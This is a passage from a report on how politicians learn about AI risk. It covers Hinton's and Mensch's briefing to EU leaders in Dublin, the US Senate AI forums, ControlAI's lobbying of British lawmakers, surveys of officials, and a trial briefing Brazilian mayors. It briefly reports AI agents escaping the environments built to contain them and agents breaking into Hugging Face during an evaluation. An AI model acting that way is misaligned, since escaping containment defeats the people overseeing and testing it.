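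Some news outlets soon mixed them up. *A mesterséges intelligencia „keresztapja” szerint az emberiség elpusztulhat* (2026), published by the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság on the eve of the meeting, attributed the three-year warning to Hinton. The Romanian outlet Digi24 opened its report by saying that superintelligent AI *will* take over within three years unless someone stops it, which is stronger than anything it quotes from either man. *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează*, from Știrile ProTV, also in Romania, used quotations from before the meeting as though Hinton had already delivered the warning to the leaders. *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026), from Turkey's NTV, attributed the estimate correctly. A prime minister whose staff briefed her from press cuttings could have arrived in Dublin misinformed about what the warning was and who gave it.

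### What the leaders repeated

Micheál Martin, the Irish prime minister and host, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told reporters about Hinton's talk that evening. LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*, a Press Association report, has the fullest version of their remarks in English. Costa spoke more about the discussion as a whole. The table compares their remarks with what Hinton had said he would tell them and with what was already public.

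| Point | Who repeated it afterwards | Where it had appeared before |
|---|---|---|
| AI could run out of control | Von der Leyen; Martin spoke of the "ruination of mankind" | Von der Leyen's speech in September, and her remarks just before the meeting |
| Developers should test AI before release, as drug companies test medicines | Von der Leyen | Hinton's interview with *El País* |
| The world needs common rules, and Europe should take the lead | Martin and von der Leyen; Costa made a similar argument | Costa's invitation; von der Leyen's September speech |
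| AI might become smarter than people within 18 months | None of the leaders whose remarks appear in these reports | Hinton's remark two days earlier |

Von der Leyen said that Hinton had set out the "enormous risks" of AI, specifically "runaway AI". She already knew about this risk, so her remark is weak evidence that she learned something from him, though he may have deepened her understanding. In her annual speech to the European Parliament two months earlier, she had warned about models that help to build better versions of themselves. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that she cited agents escaping from the environments built to contain them and treated these cases as an early sign of worse to come. On the morning of the Dublin meeting, according to Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen*, she listed the possibility of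 AI escaping control among the subjects the leaders would discuss.

Von der Leyen is more likely to have got the comparison with medicines from Hinton. He had already used it in *El País*, where, according to NTV, he argued that developers should have to show an independent body that an advanced model is safe before they release it. Von der Leyen both mentioned the comparison and explained it, saying that drug companies have to test a product intensively and be open about the results before anyone can use it. She trained as a doctor, so the comparison would have made sense to her straight away.

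Such a rule probably wouldn't have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents broke in during an evaluation and one of the models involved had not been released. Licensing drugs for sale works because an untested drug does little harm in the laboratory, but the incident suggests that an AI model can do harm while it is being tested. A leader who understood this might want rules for how companies test their models as well as for what they sell. Von der Leyen may have understood it, but her published remarks don't address it.

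Martin said that what he "took from it basically" was the need to get in at the design stage, so that AI benefits mankind. His account was more general than von der Leyen's, but it sounds more like he was putting an idea into his own words. In Toronto, Hinton had described the central difficulty as the difference between being intelligent and "wanting what we want", and Martin's remark is roughly what a layman might remember of that. Martin didn't say why it is difficult to design AI to want what we want, which is the part that worries Hinton, so someone who believed that engineers could simply choose to build a benevolent system could have said the same thing.

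Martin and von der Leyen also both reported remarks by Hinton that flattered Europe. Martin said Hinton had called it "the bastion of regulation", and von der Leyen said he wanted Europe to "initiate a global governance around AI". She added that the EU's AI Act, which critics once accused of stifling innovation, now earned "a lot of praise". Hinton probably did say these things, since two leaders independently remembered them, but they are also the parts of his talk that a European politician would most enjoy repeating. Costa's letter had put international governance on the agenda before Hinton spoke. Afterwards, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026), Costa named the G7, the G20 and the UN as places where the EU could pursue it.

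### The missing eighteen months

No leader repeated the timeline. Hinton may have decided not to mention it after all. The leaders may have heard it and not believed it, which would be defensible, since the estimate was second-hand and many AI researchers reject it. Or they may have believed it but thought a press conference was a bad place to tell 450 million people.

The omission matters because the timeline would affect a government's plans the most. The leaders agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027, twelve weeks after the Dublin meeting. By then, about a sixth of the eighteen months in Christiano's estimate, which end in May 2028, would have passed. The EU budget that Costa is counting on to pay for European AI covers 2028 to 2034, so under that estimate AI could overtake people less than five months into it. A leader who gave the estimate even a one in ten chance of being right would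 presumably want some decisions sooner, while one who gave it one in a thousand could reasonably keep to the schedule. We can't tell from the schedule whether any of the leaders had thought about the odds.

### What Mensch got across

At least one leader, Emmanuel Macron, repeated Mensch's argument almost unchanged. AFP reported in Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) that, according to his staff, Mensch told the meeting that Europe had the technology and the talent to lead in AI, and now needed speed, money and close coordination between countries. Macron wrote on social media afterwards that Europe had the talent, the energy and the technology, and now had to invest more, decide faster and act together. He also wanted European companies to get their first big contracts at home.

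Macron's post from Dublin shows what he wanted to say about AI that afternoon, which was much less than he knew or believed about it. The post isn't enough to conclude that he learned from Mensch and ignored Hinton. Macron had promoted Mistral for years, so it's at least as likely that Mensch was telling him what he already thought. Ten days later, Macron's video message to the Bridgetown summit was about AI security.

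Mensch was the only other guest. An earlier AFP report, in Boursorama's *IA* (2026), notes that his company, Mistral, had not joined the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic in calling for slower development, which it saw as an American tactic to protect a lead. The leaders might have learned a lot from hearing Mensch put this view to Hinton, but the invitation listed separate conversations with the two men. The guest list included no scientist who, like Yann LeCun, disputes Hinton's view of the danger. The leaders could hear an expert explain why AI worried him and an executive argue for moving quickly, but they would have had to work out for themselves whether the two arguments conflicted.

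### What the meeting decided

Costa had announced before the briefing that the leaders would probably return to AI in 2027, so the briefing does not appear to have prompted the discussion planned for February. His letter said it would take place at a retreat in Alden Biesen, a castle in Belgium, on a date still to be set. The February date was added in Dublin. Costa also said that the effect of AI on work would be central to a summit on social policy in 2027.

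Most of the money and deadlines related to Mensch's half of the morning. The Brussels Times lists plans for seven AI "gigafactories" (very large computing centres) costing around €30 billion, and von der Leyen's estimate that Europe needs at least €500 billion for "tech sovereignty". She promised a proposal on financing, and an envoy for industrial AI was due to report two weeks later. The most concrete proposal on safety came from Estonia and Finland, which wanted a joint European system for responding to serious AI incidents. 24hod.sk's *EÚ nechce prehrať preteky v umelej inteligencii* (2026) reports that they made it before the meeting, so it did not result from Hinton's briefing. The Brussels Times does not list it among the outcomes. The leaders also discussed war that day and settled who would represent Europe in the peace talks on Ukraine.

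The Dublin meeting provides plenty of evidence of attention, some evidence of knowledge, and no evidence yet of use, as this report defines those terms. That doesn't mean the briefing failed. The leaders were meeting informally to exchange ideas, and AFP had reported that nobody expected a major decision.

Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, came closest to showing judgement. In Cotidianul's *Consiliul European informal de la Dublin. Discuții fără decizii despre inteligenţa artificială*, he described a chain of decisions that passes through several AI systems, with no human checking each one, and ends in an accident. He said that somebody has to be responsible, but that rules that make people safe could also slow Europe down in a very intense economic competition. He called this discussion very complicated. He also worried that students would skip the reasoning and go straight to AI's answer.

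Dan's example is specific and includes both sides of the trade-off, which a politician can't easily get from a slogan. It is weaker as evidence of what the briefing taught him, because he is a mathematician by training and may have worked it out years ago, and he doesn't say whether it came from Hinton, Mensch or another leader. He also describes a different risk from Hinton's. An accident in a chain of obedient systems is a problem for courts and insurers, and people would still be in charge afterwards.

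Within weeks, Costa spoke about AI in even milder terms in a speech in Brussels. *EU faces crossroads on enlargement, AI, and economy, Costa warns*, a summary of the speech in The Brussels Times, reports that he recalled the discussion in Dublin and said AI raised questions about democracy, privacy, security, employment and human dignity. It does not mention AI escaping control. The speech covered all of the European Council's work, so he had little room for detail, but the subjects he mentioned are close to those in his own invitation, which he wrote before he heard Hinton speak.

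### Nine forums for the US Senate

American senators had far more time with experts than the EU's leaders did. Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine AI Insight Forums with more than 150 experts. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates attended the first, which lasted most of a day, along with trade union leaders and civil rights advocates. Schumer said that more than 60 of the 100 senators came.

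Chuck Schumer closed the AI forum to reporters so that people would speak freely. Senators mostly listened and could submit questions only in writing, a format Elizabeth Warren criticised at the time. Josh Hawley objected to inviting the industry's biggest companies to advise Congress in private. Warren's criticism was fair on grounds of learning as well as openness, because senators are more likely to discover what they have misunderstood by asking follow-up questions than by listening to twenty short speeches.

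The best-known result of that first day was a show of hands. Schumer asked the guests whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and by his account all of them raised a hand. The question was so broad that executives who wanted a light licensing scheme and campaigners who wanted to ban some uses of AI could both agree. The guests' answers also didn't show what the senators had understood.

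A later forum dealt with "doomsday scenarios". Yoshua Bengio, who fears that AI could cause a catastrophe, submitted a statement for it, and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who thinks such fears are overblown, also took part. Senators therefore received views from experts on both sides of the dispute in the same session, which the leaders in Dublin did not.

Schumer's group published a policy roadmap in May 2024. The group asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence, and left most of the rules to the Senate's committees. It also asked the government to define artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks) more clearly, work out how likely it is and how large the risks would be, and base policy on the answers. This was a sensible response to disagreement among experts, and it suggests that the group, or at least its staff, had learned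 that the probability was in dispute. Someone who only followed the news might not know that. But the Senate had passed no general law on frontier AI by January 2025, when Schumer's party lost its majority.

The forums gave senators more hours, more experts and more disagreement than any other briefing in this section. We don't know how much an individual senator learned, because nobody questioned the senators both before the first forum and after the last.

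### Congress, the Security Council and a king

Hinton briefed members of Congress in a closed meeting in September 2026, two months before Dublin. Closed meetings are useful for teaching because politicians can ask basic questions, such as what a neural network is, without being televised. But outsiders who want to find out what the politicians learned have to rely on what participants choose to tell them.

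Hinton said in November that he had been "going around saying" ten years, and that Christiano's lectures had alarmed him. If so, the members of Congress probably heard the longer timeline. Within about two months, he may then have given American and European politicians figures that differed almost sevenfold. Politicians who had only memorised the earlier number would now be out of date, while those who had understood Hinton's reasons for worrying could adjust, or ask what Christiano had seen that Hinton hadn't.

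The same month, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council. Its members usually read out statements that their diplomats prepared in advance, so when a minister warns about AI right after an expert does, the warning was most likely written before the expert spoke. What countries say or do afterwards would be more informative, for instance whether a country's next statement on AI corrects an error in its last one.

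In her speech to the European Parliament, von der Leyen also cited Altman and Amodei, who had both called for slower development earlier that month. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said, according to *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Business Standard. Her argument is reasonable, because people rarely exaggerate the dangers of their own product. But it relies on the executives' authority, and a politician can make it without knowing how a model might improve itself. The executives' agreement is also weaker evidence if Mistral is right that the leading American companies want to protect their position.

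King Charles's meeting on AI at Dumfries House, his charity's home in Scotland, is even harder to assess, because by convention a British monarch stays out of party politics and talks to the prime minister in private. He could learn a great deal from a day with experts and pass it on at his weekly audience with the prime minister without the public seeing any sign of it.

### A campaign group's own figures

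Unlike governments, ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, has kept a record of briefing politicians on AI. In May 2025, it reported having briefed more than 70 British lawmakers in about six months. About a third were in the House of Commons, about a third were in the House of Lords, and the rest were in the parliaments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Most of the briefings were private meetings with two of the group's staff.

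According to ControlAI, 80% to 85% of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI and had typically used ChatGPT now and then, perhaps for help with a speech. The group also asked lawmakers to back a public statement warning that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and calling for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. More than 100 parliamentarians had backed it by December 2025.

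ControlAI's briefings are useful evidence that lawmakers will make time for a small organisation most of them have never heard of, and that many will publicly endorse a strongly worded position. Its estimate of how much lawmakers already knew is also informative, because it comes from conversations rather than speeches. ControlAI had no obvious reason to flatter them, but it did have some reason to find them uninformed, since it promotes briefings as the remedy.

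The figures don't show how many lawmakers the briefings persuaded. Some who backed the statement may have already held that view, some may never have had a briefing, and others may have signed because a colleague did. Dividing 100 by 70 is therefore meaningless. Even a proper rate among those briefed would cover only people who had agreed to a meeting, and lawmakers who dismissed the subject presumably didn't answer the email. The 70 were about 4% of all members of the four parliaments.

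A bigger problem is that ControlAI measures agreement rather than understanding. It is what Roger Pielke calls an open issue advocate, and it set out to get signatures. A lawmaker might listen carefully, ask why so many researchers disagree, read LeCun on the subject and decide not to sign. She would count as a failure, even though she might be the best informed of those briefed. ControlAI would have to test lawmakers before and after the briefings to find out whether they learned anything.

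### What politicians' accounts leave out

Politeness makes all these accounts more favourable. Martin was hosting the meeting, and a prime minister is unlikely to tell reporters that his guest, a 78-year-old Nobel laureate, was unconvincing. Martin said that Hinton had called himself "a scientist, not a policy expert", but repeating the remark could also have been a courteous way to keep some distance from the policy advice. A lawmaker may also nod along in a briefing just to finish it sooner.

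Reporters then choose what to print, and they had a strong reason to prefer "ruination" to a careful sentence about testing. The public has seen only a few minutes of what 27 leaders might have said, and most of the leaders don't appear in these reports. The Danish or Greek prime minister may have understood the eighteen-month estimate and its weaknesses very well, but this wasn't reported. Selection also affects the record of what the guests said, since the press got Mensch's speech from his own staff and Hinton's mainly from politicians.

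None of the organisers measured what politicians knew beforehand. Von der Leyen's earlier speeches partly show what she already knew, and they make Hinton's influence on her look much smaller. Experts' influence on other leaders would probably look smaller too if those leaders had spoken about AI as often as she has.

Her record also shows why repeating an expert's claim is a weak sign of knowledge. In May 2025 she said that AI was expected to approach human reasoning "next year". RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that more than 70 scientists asked her to retract the statement, accused her of promoting "AI hype" from technology companies, and urged her to look for impartial evidence. They complained that she had repeated the forecast without checking it. In Dublin she repeated a scientist's warnings instead. Those warnings may be better founded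 than the forecast, but we can't tell whether she checked them without hearing why she believes them.

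## Surveys of what politicians know and believe about AI

Reporters quoted only a few of the 27 leaders who met in Dublin. In a survey, hundreds of politicians can answer the same question, often anonymously, including those who never mention AI in public. Academics and pollsters have surveyed American and British politicians about AI several times since late 2021. Nearly all of their questions were about how informed politicians feel, how worried they are or what rules they want, so the surveys measure opinions much more than knowledge.

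### Who answered

The most detailed survey covers local politicians in the United States. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys American officials, drew random samples from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The respondents held posts such as county commissioner and town councillor, and were far less senior than the heads of government at a summit.

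*How New Issues Become Polarized* describes an earlier survey of state legislators. In December 2021, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 legislators, nearly all in the country. Replies came from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%.

*MP survey 2023* (2023) is a YouGov poll for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. It covers 108 British MPs, about a sixth of the House of Commons, who answered online in May 2023, six months before the Bletchley summit. The July 2024 general election has since replaced about half of the House.

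Three American polls are newer. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) covers a March 2026 poll that 40 of Ohio's 132 state legislators answered. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) covers a CNCT Capitol Pulse survey of congressional staff. Hawkins' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) covers a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, conducted by the consultancy Penta Group.

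The table sorts their main questions by what each one measures. Quotation marks show original wording.

| Survey | Question or statement | Answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatz and colleagues | If they had to make decisions about AI now, "I would feel adequately informed to do so" | 30% agreed, 52% disagreed | Feeling informed |
| Appraise | Whether they understand what AI means for citizens and society | 23% said they did | Feeling informed |
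| Jacobson and colleagues | A choice of two views, one of them that AI's "social and ethical risks are a major concern" | 73% chose this one | Worry |
| Hatz and colleagues | "AI should be regulated by the government" | 56% agreed in 2022, 74% in 2023 | Policy preference |
| CNCT Capitol Pulse, in the Institute for Family Studies article | Whether they want a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules | 57% did | Policy preference |
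| Penta Group, in Hawkins | Whether AI informs their view of a topic | 17% said yes in 2025, 27% in 2026 | Source of information |
| Ohio poll, in Axios | Whether they use AI in their work as legislators | Most did | Use of AI tools |

### Feeling informed and being informed

None of the questions in the table has a right answer. A politician may feel well informed after reading one article, and less sure after a morning listening to Hinton and LeCun disagree. The share of politicians who say they understand AI could therefore fall after a good briefing or rise after a bad one.

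The local officials' answers also depend on which decisions they had in mind. Hatz and colleagues asked about decisions in the official's own position, and 57% of respondents thought their local government was unlikely to face any decisions about AI in the next few years. A county commissioner might agree with the statement because they know enough to choose between two suppliers of traffic cameras, without having heard that AI might escape human control.

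The British figure is imprecise. Even if YouGov's sample was as good as a random one, the true share of MPs who felt they understood AI could have been anywhere from 16% to 30%. The MPs' other answers show that their opinions about AI depended little on whether they felt informed about it. Verdict reports that 45% of the same MPs thought AI was developing too fast, so at least 22% of MPs held that view without claiming to understand AI's implications. Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* reports that just 6% believed existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI. The MPs may have been right about the regulators, but most of them didn't claim to understand AI's implications themselves.

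Answers about policy are even weaker evidence of understanding, because an aide could support or oppose a policy without knowing what a frontier model is. The question for congressional aides also described the policy as a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules, and few people would tell a pollster they opposed something described that way. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports almost identical support among Republican aides (57.5%) and Democratic ones (57%), which is useful for counting votes for a bill.

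"I don't know" answers are harder to interpret. About a quarter of the local officials chose this answer when Hatz and colleagues asked how AI would affect international conflicts (26%) and the chance of a war between great powers (24%). Some had probably never thought about it, while others may have thought about it carefully and concluded that nobody can know, which is defensible. In their main analysis, Hatz and colleagues counted these answers on AI's effects as neutral, halfway between an increase and a decrease. They acknowledged that uncertainty isn't the same as neutrality and repeated the analysis a second way, and all the significant results held.

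Researchers can test officials' knowledge directly. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) compared how American officials and members of the public answered the same factual questions, though not about AI. The officials were consistently more accurate, but Republican and Democratic officials disagreed about the facts as much as Republican and Democratic voters did. If the same is true of AI, officials know more about it than the public does, but their mistakes still tend to follow party lines.

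A similar test on AI could include questions about what METR's time horizon measures and whether a developer can switch off a model that people have already downloaded. It could also test judgement with a question about whether AI researchers agree on the risk of extinction, since surveys show that they don't.

Without a test like this, the evidence on what politicians know comes mostly from people who deal with them. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* quotes Samuel Hammond, the chief economist of a Washington think tank, who says a typical request from congressional staff is "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. The member of Congress is paying attention to AI but may know nothing about the subject. However, Hammond hears mainly from offices that need help, since those with their own expert have less reason to call him.

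### A large shift without a summit

Support for government regulation of AI rose by 18 percentage points between the two waves of the local survey, from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share of officials who expected AI's effects up to 2100 to be positive fell from 37% in 2022 to 22% in 2023, while the share who expected negative effects rose from 35% to 55%. The question about AI's effects was also used to measure the outcome of an experiment within the survey, so it is a less clean measure of opinion than the others.

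Yet the officials' expectations about particular effects, such as surveillance, jobs or war, did not change by a statistically significant amount between the waves, and neither did their support for particular policies. If the officials had spent the year learning how AI works, one might expect their views on at least some of these effects to change. They seem to have become more uneasy about AI rather than more knowledgeable. But each respondent saw only some of the questions, so the survey could have missed modest changes. Hatz and colleagues concluded that the extra attention to AI had not yet made local officials more confident or better prepared.

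ChatGPT, GPT-4, several image generators and a great deal of news coverage all appeared between the survey waves. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the shift, but Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences. Different people answered in each year, so the survey can't show that any individual official changed their mind.

Both waves of the survey came before the Bletchley summit, so the 18-point rise between them happened without any AI summit. A change in politicians' opinions after a summit is therefore weak evidence that the summit caused it.

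### Who fills in the form

Jacobson and colleagues count their respondents as "legislative offices" because a staff member may have answered for the legislator. Penta Group combined policymakers and senior staff in one sample. Aides in Congress are 27 years old on average, according to the Institute for Family Studies, and many of them have probably used a chatbot more than their employers. When an aide fills in the form, the survey measures the office's collective knowledge. That may matter more for the quality of a bill than the politician's own knowledge, but it is weak evidence of whether the politician could answer a question about AI at a hearing.

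Surveys about AI can also over-represent politicians who are already interested in it. If one legislator in ten follows AI closely, and these legislators are five times as likely as the rest to open an email about it, they would make up more than a third of the respondents. The state legislators who replied to Jacobson and colleagues resembled all state legislators in sex, chamber and length of service, though Republicans were 65% of the sample and 54% of the population. These comparisons can't show whether the respondents were unusually interested in AI, and about 98% of the people invited didn't answer.

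The Ohio poll may have less of this problem. It is a recurring survey on all kinds of policy, so legislators didn't need to care about AI to take part, and about 30% of them responded. However, 40 people from one state are too small a sample to draw many conclusions about American legislators in general.

None of these surveys compares politicians who attended a summit or an expert briefing with politicians who did not. ControlAI's record of its meetings with British lawmakers comes closest. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts the politicians who signed the group's statement after a meeting, excluding those who signed without one. This is a fairer measure than a count of all signatures, but it still has no comparison group.

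The post also lists what followed in Parliament, including two House of Lords debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, which ControlAI had helped to draft, to a cybersecurity bill. Proposing an amendment commits an MP to more than adding a signature does, and it could count as using what they had learned. But if campaigners supplied much of the wording, the MPs may not have needed to understand it very well.

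### Whether politicians listen to experts

Politicians say they want to hear from academics about AI. Jacobson and colleagues asked state legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them. On average, both parties ranked academics and think tanks second on ethical and social questions and third on security and economic competition. The parties disagreed much more about private companies, which Republicans ranked one standard deviation higher than Democrats.

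By 2026, AI had come to shape policymakers' views about as much as experts and web searches did, according to Hawkins's account of a Penta Group survey. A legislator who asks a chatbot whether AI is dangerous is using a product made by a company she may have to regulate.

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, tested how American state and local policymakers respond to expert evidence, rather than asking whom they listen to. He showed policymakers established expert findings on three policy debates, which, judging by the research he cites, included rent control and genetically modified crops. He chose the debates so that some findings would be awkward for Republicans and others for Democrats. He compared policymakers who had seen a finding with those who hadn't, and also compared the same policymakers' answers before and after seeing one. In both comparisons, policymakers moved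 towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their party.

The sample was good by the standards of this field. According to Lee's online appendix, CivicPulse, where he is managing director, invited a random selection from a contact list that covers about 98% of the relevant local governments. In *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, Hicks, Bondi and colleagues reproduced the published results almost perfectly. A later experiment with local officials, described in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, also found that strong evidence can shift their attitudes.

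Congress's own documents suggest a less open-minded attitude. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, *Science*, 2025) examined 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees. Committee documents were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite a scientific paper when Democrats controlled the committee. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, its documents cited science 196 more times on average over the next two years.

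The two parties also cited mostly different papers. Only 5% to 6% of the papers in the study were cited by both sides, compared with the 12% to 13% that Furnas and colleagues would expect if party made no difference. A follow-up paper, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), found a similar gap, with 6.7% of papers cited by both sides against an expected 14.1%.

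Part of the gap exists because the parties work on different subjects, but it remained when Furnas and colleagues compared documents with nearly identical titles. In one pair, a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank both wrote about the minimum wage. Together they cited 62 papers, only one of which appeared in both documents. The left-leaning think tank cited research on how the effects are distributed, while the right-leaning one cited almost only research on employment. Both documents could have been accurate and still left out much of the relevant research.

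Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in and around American government, including congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists and judges. Among Democrats, 96% at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, and 44% trusted them completely. Among Republicans, the figures were 64% and 10%. Even complete trust in scientists wouldn't help much with AI risk, because leading AI scientists such as Hinton and LeCun disagree about it.

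Citations are an imperfect sign of what politicians have read. The hearing documents are mainly transcripts and witnesses' prepared statements, so many of the citations presumably came from the witnesses. Furnas and colleagues also acknowledge that a committee may cite a paper to support a position it already holds. The study is therefore better evidence of which science the parties find useful to cite in public than of what individual members know.

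Lee's findings and those of Furnas and colleagues are compatible if politicians accept evidence they are shown but look mainly for evidence that suits them. This would be an argument for summits and briefings, because the host chooses the speakers and politicians of every party hear the same ones. But Lee used findings that experts had already established, and there is no such finding on how likely AI is to escape human control. On that question, a politician who moves towards whichever expert is speaking will end up with the view of the expert the host invited.

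Jacobson and colleagues report that six academics testified on Colorado's 2022 bill to restrict facial recognition. All six supported the restrictions, so legislators heard no academic argue against them. The bill won more Republican votes than a bill on AI in insurance pricing the year before, when no academic testified, but the two bills were too different to show that the academics changed any votes.

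## Experiments that gave evidence to politicians and officials

Lee's experiment, in which American policymakers moved towards expert findings, is one of a few trials in which researchers gave evidence to people in government and measured what changed. When researchers choose at random who gets a briefing, the two groups should be alike on average at the start, so a large difference afterwards probably comes from the briefing. Summits don't allow such a fair comparison, because leaders choose whether to attend.

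### How far evidence should move an estimate

Several of these trials measure belief updating, which is the change in a person's estimate after receiving new evidence. Suppose a mayor thinks that sending reminder letters to taxpayers would raise tax payments by 5%. Her uncertainty has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, meaning she thinks there's about a two in three chance that the true figure is between 3% and 7%. Then she reads a study that found an effect of 1%.

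How far she should move depends on how precise the study is. Baley and Veldkamp (2022), in *Bayesian Learning*, define precision as one divided by the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, use a rule that one can write as

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

where k is the variance of the old estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the study's. If the study's standard error is 2, both variances are 4, so k is one half and the mayor should move halfway, from 5 to 3. If the standard error is 4, the study's variance is 16 and k falls to 4/20.

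| Study's standard error | k | Correct new estimate | Doubt that remains (standard deviation) | Estimate of someone who ignores precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 3 |

A mayor who ignores precision moves her estimate to 3% after either study, which is too far after the weaker one. Another mayor who already believed the effect was 1% should keep that estimate after either study but become more confident in it. How much a politician's estimate changes is therefore a poor measure of how much they learned.

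The rule also assumes that each piece of evidence is new. If an adviser tells the first mayor that the effect is 1%, a figure he took from the stronger study she has just read, she should stay at 3. If she treats him as a separate source of equal quality, she will move to 2.3. Hinton's remark about eighteen months raises the same problem. He got the figure from Paul Christiano, so a leader who had already read about Christiano's lecture should not have counted Hinton's remark as a second estimate.

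### A research briefing at a convention of mayors

The closest thing to a randomised summit session took place in Brasília in October and November 2016, at a convention that Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities holds every four years for mayors who have just won an election. Each mayor attended for two days, chose among parallel training sessions and met other politicians. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues studied 1,818 mayors who were going, all from municipalities of between 5,000 and 100,000 people. They randomly chose 881 and invited them by email and text message to an extra session on how to raise local tax revenue. The other 937 received no invitation.

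In the 45-minute session, an experienced local instructor explained how researchers measure a policy's effects, showed the mayors a sample reminder letter, and described studies of such letters. The main estimate was that the letters raise tax compliance by 12%. The mayors had 15 minutes for questions and took home a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which group each mayor was in telephoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders, and reached at least one official in 81% of them.

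| Outcome | Without the briefing | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipality sends reminders, effect of inviting the mayor | 31.7% | +4.0 points | 2.1 |
| Municipality sends reminders, effect of the mayor attending | 31.7% | +10.3 points | 5.3 |
| Error in estimating the effect of reminders, effect of the mayor attending | 7.0 points | −1.4 points | 0.5 |

The working-paper version of *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2019) estimates the effect of an invitation by comparing all the mayors on the invitation list with all the others. Only 37.9% of those on the list attended, so the invited group includes many who spent the time networking or in another session. Fewer than 1% of the other mayors attended.

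To estimate the effect of attending, Hjort and colleagues assumed that an invitation could change a municipality's policy only by getting its mayor to attend. On that assumption, the whole 4-point difference comes from the roughly two fifths of invited mayors who attended, so the average effect on them was about 10 points. The researchers couldn't just compare mayors who attended with those who didn't, because mayors with a degree were 15 points more likely to attend and may have been more willing to try new policies anyway. The assumption isn't perfect, because the researchers later emailed a link to the printed summary to invited mayors who hadn't attended. Few clicked on it, but if any acted on what they read, the estimate for attending is a little too high.

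The 4-point figure is the relevant one for a summit host deciding whether to add a session, because some leaders won't attend. A leader deciding whether to attend can learn more from the 10-point figure, at least if she resembles the mayors who accepted the invitation. It means that for every ten mayors who attended, about one municipality sent reminders that otherwise wouldn't have.

Both figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of attending runs from about zero to 21 points, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The effect of an invitation is significant only when the researchers adjust for the characteristics of the mayors and municipalities. A trial of this precision could reliably detect an invitation effect of about 6 points or more. When a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, a positive result tends to exaggerate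 it, as Vivalt and Coville point out about small studies in economics. The true effect of attending may well be less than 10 points.

The mayors also seem to have remembered some of what they were told. In municipalities without the briefing, officials' estimates of the effect of reminders were on average 7 points away from 12%, the figure the instructor had given, and attendance cut that error by a fifth. Tax officials whose mayor had attended were also closer to 12%, although they had not attended. If knowledge spread to staff in the same way after a summit, less of it would be lost when leaders left office. But nobody knows the true effect of reminders in any particular town, so the phone survey tested whether officials remembered and accepted a number, which is knowledge in the sense used here, and not whether they could judge how reliable it was.

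### Informing the mayors or selling them a policy

Some of the effect may have come from persuasion. The instructor described one policy, its benefits and how to copy it, without setting out alternatives. In Roger Pielke's terms, she was probably closer to an issue advocate than to an honest broker. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a bare recommendation, without any research, might have worked just as well. Some mayors may also have adopted the letters simply because they hadn't heard of them, although almost a third of the municipalities in the comparison group already used reminders.

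The researchers found no increase in other ways of raising revenue, such as financial incentives for taxpayers. One might expect an increase if the session had only made tax collection seem more urgent, which is another possible explanation. A better test would be to show some mayors evidence that a popular policy doesn't work. If they dropped the policy, the research probably persuaded them, because a trusted host's enthusiasm couldn't explain the change.

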